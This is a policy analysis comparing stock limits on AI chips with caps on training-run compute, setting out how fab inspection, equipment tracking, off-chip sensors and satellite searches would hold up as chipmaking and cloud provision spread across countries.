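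Fabs also guard trade secrets. An inspector who can see enough to verify production may also see how the fab gets its yields, or an unreleased design belonging to Apple or Nvidia. Nuclear inspections raise similar fears. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how host countries deal with them partly by having their own staff accompany inspectors throughout. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could review chip designs under tight information security. That would be easier to arrange between allies than between the United States and China, whose companies compete in the same market.

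Interrupting a fab would also be expensive. Nuclear plants usually shut down for full stock-takes, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that inspections cost the average plant two days of output a year. It estimates that, even if chips produced all of the world's income, inspecting AI chips would cost about 0.006% of world output, three times its figure for nuclear inspections. But this assumes that inspectors could verify a fab's output without stopping the fab, and the costs could be much higher if they could not.

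### Tracking chipmaking machines and their parts

Inspectors could also track the machines that a fab needs. The toolmaker would register each machine at delivery, and the owner would report when it moved, sold or scrapped one. Inspectors could then compare these records with orders for spare parts. If a fab declared eight lithography machines but ordered replacement lasers for ten, they could ask it to explain the difference.

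Scher and colleagues' draft treaty contains a legal basis for this. It would require both the United States and China to approve each transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, including transfers within one country. If Shanghai Aishengna sold a lithography machine to SMIC for AI chips, the Chinese government would need American consent, and a sale from Applied Materials to Intel would need Chinese consent. The draft would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, which would slow the arrival of new toolmakers. Either government would find these terms hard to accept, especially if it was trying to stop relying on the other's suppliers.

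Scher and Thiergart are less confident about tracking equipment and materials than about inspecting fabs. They rate the feasibility of tracking as medium and expect it to take one to three years to prepare. They also doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Still, they think the narrow supply of critical components such as EUV machines would probably let governments prevent secret chip production for years.

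This method gets only slightly more expensive as more countries make chips, provided that they buy the same machines. A new Rapidus fab in Japan, for example, adds one address to ASML's delivery list. But once a country builds its own machines, inspectors would have to enter the new toolmaker's factories and those of its main suppliers. A toolmaker like ASML has thousands of suppliers, so inspectors could not track every part and would have to concentrate on the few that are hardest to replace, such as lasers and optics. Their tracking would have gaps from the start, because Chinese fabs already buy some parts on the grey market.

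### Why a secret fab is harder to hide than a secret data center

A data center needs a building, electricity, cooling and chips, and many ordinary businesses buy all of these except the chips. A fab needs many specialised machines, very pure materials, experienced engineers and years of work. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden fabs to stay easier to find than hidden data centers.

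A secret fab could be small, however. Ten thousand Ascend 950s would need about 400 wafers, which a fab with a capacity of 12,000 wafers a month could process in a day. Spread over a year, that is about 33 wafers a month. Nobody would notice the output, but the owner would still need nearly the full range of machines, as well as memory and packaging. Inspectors would be more likely to notice those purchases than the building, so tracking machines is very important for finding fabs.

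Several developments could remove this advantage. If dangerous models needed fewer chips, or chips that older machines can print, a government could use equipment that many ordinary fabs already own. If a country made its own machines, the purchases would not appear in any foreign company's sales records. Barnett also considers a new way to make chips without huge factories, but calls it speculative and unlikely soon. Scher and Thiergart worry that a superintelligent AI system might invent one.

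The spread of legitimate chipmaking would also make the search harder. A single order for etching machines stands out in a country with no chip industry but looks like routine expansion in one with 30 fabs.

### Checking chips with separate devices

Inspectors could check how chips are used at data centers they know about without relying on the companies that made the chips. This off-chip verification uses devices outside the chip, whereas Nvidia or another designer would have to build in on-chip controls. Baker and colleagues describe two main types of device: network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which record physical quantities such as power draw and temperature.

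The operator would declare its workloads, and inspectors would compare the declaration with the readings. A large secret job should show up in one of three ways: the declared jobs take longer than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use looks wrong. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts, but its declared work should need only 8. Inspectors could then ask about the extra 2 megawatts, which is enough to run about 2,000 of the chips.

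Researchers have started to test whether the electric current flowing into a chip can verify its declared workload. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), they recorded the current into an Nvidia H200 while it trained AI models, ran finished ones and did non-AI work. They also hid training inside work declared as serving users, as a cheat would. Inspectors would need similar recordings for chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei, because each design draws power differently.

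Power readings from a whole building are much less informative. Ansari points out that they cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling without other evidence, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. Without knowing that rate, an inspectorate would struggle to accuse a government of a violation.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway for all data entering or leaving a data center. The gateway would record the time and a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that changes if any of the data changes. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. The design is still a schematic, and inspectors would need other tests to determine whether the declared work was allowed.

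A cruder method is to limit the cabling between chips. Training with 2025 methods needs far more data to pass between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors and cameras could check the wiring no matter who made the chips. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in one to two years. The limit would become less effective as developers learned to train models over slower links.

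If chipmaking spreads, off-chip devices have two big advantages. Inspectors can fit them to chips already in use, and they don't have to trust the chips' maker. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more than adding these devices. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Off-chip verification is less precise. If the readings at a site with 10,000 H100s were off by 5%, the error could hide 500 chips, more than the 290 needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days but far fewer than the 29,000 needed for 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues conclude that it suits rules that can tolerate some undeclared use. Reducing the error might require a sensor or tap on every chip, so manufacturers would have to make millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less exact. Capturing all the data that chips exchange would be harder still, because engineers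 would have to redesign the hardware that carries it, some of which is in the same package as the chip.

The data center's owner also has to trust the devices, which could contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides examine, and having owners scan the devices and take some apart at random. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is optimistic that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install such hardware. Baker and colleagues emphasize that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

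The cost of verification depends on how many chips and data centers exist, and hardly at all on how many countries make chips. Each new chip designer makes verification somewhat less reliable, because inspectors have to learn how its chips behave. They could test sample chips, but a hostile maker might have rigged the samples. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on trusted chips and comparing the results. Fully simulating the suspect chip would avoid using it, but one expert they interviewed thought this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the chip.

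### Finding data centers from outside

None of these devices helps at a site that inspectors have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outside searches miss data centers smaller than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Larger sites are mostly visible if nobody tries to hide them.

Satellite images can help identify large data centers by their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a 10-megawatt site usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, even though its chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. Smaller data centers are harder to identify this way because they use the same cooling equipment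 as hospitals and hotels.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite could see | Data centers this size or larger, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

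Evidence from searches is limited but points the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish the detection limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it is unclear whether they could locate sites of 1,000.

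Images can also show how large a site is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center catalogue explains that images with 30 centimetres or less per pixel show the number of fans on each cooling unit, which Epoch AI uses to estimate how much power the computers can draw. A few cooling methods are not clearly visible from outside the building.

The world has few enough large data centers for inspectors to visit them all. Even 1,325 visits a year would be less than half of the roughly 2,900 inspections the IAEA carried out each year around 2020. Visiting every site above 0.1 megawatts once a year would take three to ten times as many inspections as the IAEA carried out. These estimates cover data centers of all kinds and probably miss some private and Chinese sites.

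Electricity records can help identify data centers, because data centers draw steady power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so a large, steady load does not show that a building holds AI chips. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Small AI sites are also hard to identify, because a load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of a supermarket. Training the open model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 0.15 megawatts.

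Satellite images and electricity records fail for different reasons, so using both finds more sites. If each missed 30% of sites independently, together they would miss 9%. A government hiding a data center would try to evade both, perhaps by generating its own power and putting the chips in a building that already has heavy cooling. A 100,000-chip site needs about 100 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart point out that US naval reactors each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Sensors that detect vibrations from fans and compressors can confirm a suspected underground site, but only from nearby.

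Because of this kind of concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Governments would then depend more on people to reveal violations. Baker and colleagues recommend programmes that let employees report violations confidentially, because these need no new technology. How well the programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

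The limit in H100-equivalents will also rise as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing speed per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents after two years, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The H100 dates from 2022, so a site full of the newest chips probably already exceeds 10,000 H100-equivalents.

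Satellite searches would not cost more if chipmaking spread to more firms, since a data center looks the same whoever made its chips. But searchers would lose their best guide to how much compute is left to find. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper limit of a million missing chips relies on sales estimates, mostly for a few companies that publish accounts. If estimates of China's 2026 output were wrong by half, the error would be about 550,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill five hidden sites of 100,000 each.

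## Which limit holds up better as fabrication and cloud provision spread

If several countries made their own AI chips, governments would lose some of the evidence they need to enforce both limits. Most published proposals assume the industry will stay concentrated, and none of those discussed so far ranks the two limits for a less concentrated industry. The rankings below are therefore inferred from how each limit works. As before, the arithmetic assumes that H100s run at 40% of their rated speed.

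The comparison depends on which kind of stock limit governments choose. The 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose applies only outside monitored sites and mainly helps enforce a run cap. The real alternative to a run cap is a ceiling on the total number of chips, enforced with production quotas. From here on, "stock limit" means this kind of ceiling.

### Five ways the industry could develop

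With today's supply chain, inspectors would have the most trouble with chips sold before they began counting. Inspectors could track new chips from the few factories that make them, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites that already have 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days but would need 290 days to reach 10²⁷.

If governments set the cap at 10²⁷, inspectors might first struggle to account for the use of chips they already knew about. Suppose they lost track of 6% of a developer's compute, the error rate Dean and Larsen think is achievable. A developer with three times as many chips as OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could then hide a 10²⁷ run in that 6%.

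The industry could also spread to more countries without any new firms. TSMC might make AI chips in five countries, using the same machines and the same three memory suppliers. Inspectors could still compare the total in its accounts with the memory makers' deliveries. Checks would be weakest at a factory whose host government turned inspectors away, but memory deliveries would still set an upper bound on its output.

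Quotas would be harder to maintain than the chip inventory that inspectors would keep under a run cap. Under the quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, TSMC would need five national licences, and it could seek the most generous one from whichever government most wanted its factory. A run cap would need no such licences, and the inventory would become only slightly less accurate.

Cloud computing could spread even if chipmaking did not. By Epoch AI's figures, companies other than the five hyperscalers owned about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 200 companies shared those equally, each would have 29,000, about enough for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A customer could hide that run if one of the 200 kept poor records or refused to share them, whereas a run of 10²⁷ would take ten companies working together. So a regulator enforcing a run cap would first lose the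 ability to add up a customer's use across clouds. Ansari points out that cloud records also leave out chips that companies run on their own premises.

A stock limit depends much less on who rents out the chips, because inspectors would still count them at TSMC and the memory makers. The registry would become less reliable, since 200 owners would probably buy, sell and move chips more often than five would. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases and encouraging them to rent chips remotely, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centers.

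The situation would be very different if a country built a complete supply chain and stayed outside the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that domestic chip production would remove the opportunity for control that the centralized supply chain now provides. Inspectors would have no factory records from that country, and outside estimates might be poor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* relies partly on earnings reports and company disclosures, which a state-owned chipmaker might not publish. If governments did not know the world's total compute, they could not enforce a ceiling on it.

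A run cap would also fail inside that country, because its government could keep inspectors out of its data centers, but the cap would still work in member countries. Inspectors there could check domestic developers and attach off-chip devices to any chips imported from the outside country. Member countries could also search the outside country by satellite. A 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 290 megawatts, and satellites reliably show sites above 10 megawatts, so a developer would have to split the run among about 30 smaller sites to hide it. However, satellite images would not show whether a large data center was training a model, so governments would have to act on suspicion.

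Neither limit would bind a country that hadn't adopted it. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt globally, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

Several independent supply chains would make both limits harder to enforce, even if most of the countries joined. A stock limit would require them to agree on how much each could produce, and inspectors would need access to factories in all of them. Where one government controlled every stage of production, inspectors would have no figures from outside companies to check. A run cap would require an inventory that included every maker's chips. Barnett would use export controls on chipmaking equipment to try to prevent independent supply chains from developing. At a minimum, governments should send the equipment only to countries likely to accept verification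 later.

| Industry | First step to fail under a stock limit | First step to fail under a run cap | Which holds up better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's supply chain | Finding chips sold before counting began | The same search, or at 10²⁷ FLOP, checking the largest developers' work | Stock limit for new chips, otherwise about equal |
| Same chipmakers in more countries | Agreeing and enforcing quotas with each host government | Finding older chips, as today | Run cap, slightly |
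| Many clouds using the same chips | Keeping the registry current after sales | Adding up a customer's use across clouds | Stock limit |
| One independent supply chain outside the agreement | Counting the outside country's chips | Inspecting the outside country's data centers | Run cap, but only in member countries |
| Several independent supply chains | Agreeing on a quota for each producer | Completing the inventory of chips | Run cap near 10²⁷ FLOP, neither at 10²⁴ |

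### What a 3% leak would allow

How much these failures matter depends on the size of the cap. Suppose a producer makes one million H100-equivalents a year, slightly less than Chinese companies are on course to make in 2026, and 3% never reach the registry. That share is plausible because, by Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers took about the same share of the world's AI compute into China under US export controls.

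The missing 30,000 chips would be only 0.15% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025, but they would be enough to complete one run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

| Run cap | Time for the 30,000 chips to reach it | Leak needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 23 hours | 0.03% of a year's output |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 days | 0.3% |
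| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96 days | 2.9% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6 years | 29% |

A cap of 10²⁷ would therefore withstand one year's leak, but a cap of 10²⁴ would not, because the owner of the missing chips could do about 100 prohibited runs in 100 days. To prevent even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.97% of the producer's chips, far more than export enforcement has achieved.

The missing chips would also accumulate, reaching 90,000 after three years. Together they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 320 days. Better records in the fourth year would not locate these chips, which is one reason Barnett rates losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse.

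If governments had set a stock limit of 20 million chips to slow AI development generally, the same leak of 30,000 chips would make almost no difference. If they wanted to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous model, the leak would be serious, because one hidden cluster could hold all 30,000, nearly 1,900 times the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow.

Spreading production among more companies does not by itself increase the number of chips that go missing. Nvidia should make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 3% of that is 690,000, enough for two 10²⁷ runs at once. If 23 companies in different countries each made a million H100-equivalents and lost 3%, the total loss would be the same. But one company refusing all inspection could matter more than careless records at all the others, because its entire million would be missing, while the other 22 would together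 lose only 660,000.

### The case for limiting the stock of chips

Chip factories are large and few, and they would remain so if the industry spread out. Even if new chipmakers tripled the number of modern fabs that the main firms had in 2023, inspectors would have fewer than 240 to visit, which is below the lowest estimate for data centers above 10 megawatts. Most of those fabs would not be making AI chips. Barnett also expects governments to find new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

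Inspectors can also check the number of chips without examining anybody's software. As Sastry and colleagues put it, "chips can be counted", and inspectors can measure each chip's speed and memory too. Finding out what a chip is doing is harder, because the chip receives only a long sequence of very basic instructions. The work may also include customers' personal data or trade secrets. A stock limit would let governments avoid most of these privacy conflicts.

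A stock limit would also give cloud companies a smaller role. They would have to declare the chips they own, like any other owner, but would not have to monitor their customers. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to decide who gets access to computing power, because cloud companies have a profit motive to give customers too much. With a stock limit, regulators would not have to rely on hundreds of new clouds to carry out those decisions honestly.

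A limit on chips would also help if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China limit annual chip production, partly so that no country could stockpile chips, withdraw and quickly build a superintelligent system. A country that left a run-cap agreement with five million H100s could complete a 10²⁷ run in six days, but would need 58 days with 500,000. The smaller stockpile would give other governments longer to respond, whoever had made the chips.

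The main objection to the ceiling is that it stops working if a large producer doesn't join. If member countries held their stock at 20 million H100-equivalents while an outside country added a million a year, the outsider would have a fifth of the world's compute after five years. It could then do 17 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once. Member governments would face pressure to raise the ceiling, and their chipmakers would have lost sales for nothing.

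The members would also have few good ways to punish the outside country. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips, which their draft normally denies to non-members, will encourage countries to join. They also mention banning non-members from renting chips in member countries. A country with a complete supply chain would not need to buy or rent the members' chips. The remaining options would include sanctions and, in an extreme case, disrupting the country's AI projects by other means.

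A tight stock limit might even encourage countries to build independent supply chains. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that any further controls on compute would probably give US adversaries more reason to do so. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict rules speed up a rival's own innovation and buyers can evade very loose ones. The model doesn't cover limits that apply to everyone, but these could cause a similar problem.

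A stock limit would probably create a stronger incentive than a high run cap to look for chips outside the agreement, because it would affect many more buyers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Many other owners use their chips to run finished models or train small ones. A stock limit would make chips scarcer for them too, and they might welcome another supplier.

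### The case for limiting training runs

A cap on training runs would not restrict buyers who don't do the largest runs, and monitored chip stocks could keep growing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a similar argument for safety rules that apply above a compute threshold. Only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and each does them once or twice a year, so the rules would burden few firms. A ban above the same threshold would also affect few firms if governments kept the threshold high.

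A run cap also needs no agreement on how to divide production. Scher and colleagues cite arms control precedents for both kinds of limit. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped every underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons, much as a run cap sets one maximum for every training run. The 1991 START treaty limited each side to a total of 6,000 deployed warheads, a number that only the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on.

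Countries that make chips would each want a share of any production quota, so every new producer would reopen negotiations. The existing producers would have to accept smaller quotas or raise the total. However, a new producer could join an agreement to cap the compute used in training runs by accepting the same limit as everyone else.

But the same limit would require a bigger sacrifice from some countries than from others. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their draft. A country far behind the leaders would lose little by promising not to exceed a run size that none of its companies could reach. The leading country would give up an advantage and have to trust that its rivals were not using the time to prepare a secret run.

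Inspectors enforcing a run cap can also take off-chip measurements and rerun declared work, and neither method depends on who made the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could classify work from high-level measurements of the chips, probably with only minor changes to existing technology and without access to the code. If the measurements proved inadequate, governments could shut the site down. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the most reliable fallback, because the operator can cut power to every chip in a building from one place.

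Off-chip methods have limits that would matter more as the number of chip designs grew. Baker and colleagues point out that network taps are useful only if traffic is unencrypted or inspectors have the key. Sharing the key could make the data center less secure. Each new chip designer might also use a different networking system, which would need its own taps.

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. In the leak example, inspectors enforcing a run cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could miss 30,000 chips and still have time to find them, but with a cap of 10²⁴ they would need a nearly perfect count. If a supply chain outside the agreement made such a count impossible, a low run cap would fail just as surely as a stock limit.

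Controls built into chips would not solve this problem, because the new chipmakers would have to install them. Ansari warns that regulators can require these controls only while chipmaking stays concentrated, and that the years needed to develop and spread them leave "essentially no margin for delay". Even if work began now, the controls would not be widespread until about 2032, which is also the earliest the AI Futures Project expects China to make 7-nanometre chips commercially with its own lithography machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that governments require the controls and verify that new chips meet the specification, but a producer outside the agreement could ignore the requirement.

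Regulators would also lose their main way of punishing developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring companies that refuse oversight from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. That threat is serious while nearly all such chips come from suppliers that cooperate with the regulator, but it would be much weaker if a company could move its training to a country with its own chipmaker.

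### Whether hidden data centers are still the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a different conclusion about which step fails first because they study what happens as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips that already exist. For each task they look for a "breaking point", the cluster size at which enforcement stops working.

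As clusters shrink, the search for hidden chips breaks down first, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips gets only somewhat harder, because inspectors follow each chip from the factory. Monitoring a known site also depends little on its size, though inspectors would have more sites to visit.

This ranking depends on the supply chain staying concentrated, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect in the coming years. Their forecast is reasonable in that China is unlikely to have a complete independent supply chain before the 2030s. But Chinese companies already make about a million H100-equivalents a year, and inspectors would find few of those chips in TSMC's records. Inspectors could count them at SMIC and Huawei if China joined the agreement, but otherwise the supply chain is already too dispersed for a complete count.

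Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only whether enforcement was technically feasible. They left out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, which they acknowledge may become obstacles before the technical limits do, and did not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. These problems grow most as chipmaking spreads to more countries.

Some conclusions about compute limits would hold even without a concentrated supply chain. Small data centers would still be hard to find, because a building's heat and electricity use do not depend on who made the chips inside. Inspectors at a known site could still shut it down if the government let them in. Secret fabs would probably remain easier to find than secret data centers, though the difference would be smaller in a country that made its own chipmaking machines.

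The conclusion about secret fabs would matter less, however, because a government outside the agreement would have no reason to hide its fabs. It could build them openly, as China does now, and refuse to report their output. Foreign governments might have satellite pictures of every fab and still not know how many AI chips were made there.

Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback for new chips, a complete halt to production, would also fail, because governments could halt production in an independent supply chain only with the producing country's consent or by extreme measures such as sabotage or military force.

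Governments would have to search for hidden chips continually, not only when a country joins the agreement. With the 3% leak in the earlier example, enough chips would go missing each year to fill three sites of 10,000 chips each. Without production records, searchers would not know when they had found them all.

Tracking new chips holds up well as clusters get smaller, but if a producer refuses inspection, tracking fails for clusters of every size. Searches would still find many of the largest sites, so the methods would fail in a different order. This is an inference from Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, and it reverses their ranking for high caps. A government enforcing a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP against a country with its own chipmakers would rely mainly on satellites and intelligence agencies, the methods that fail first when the cap is low.
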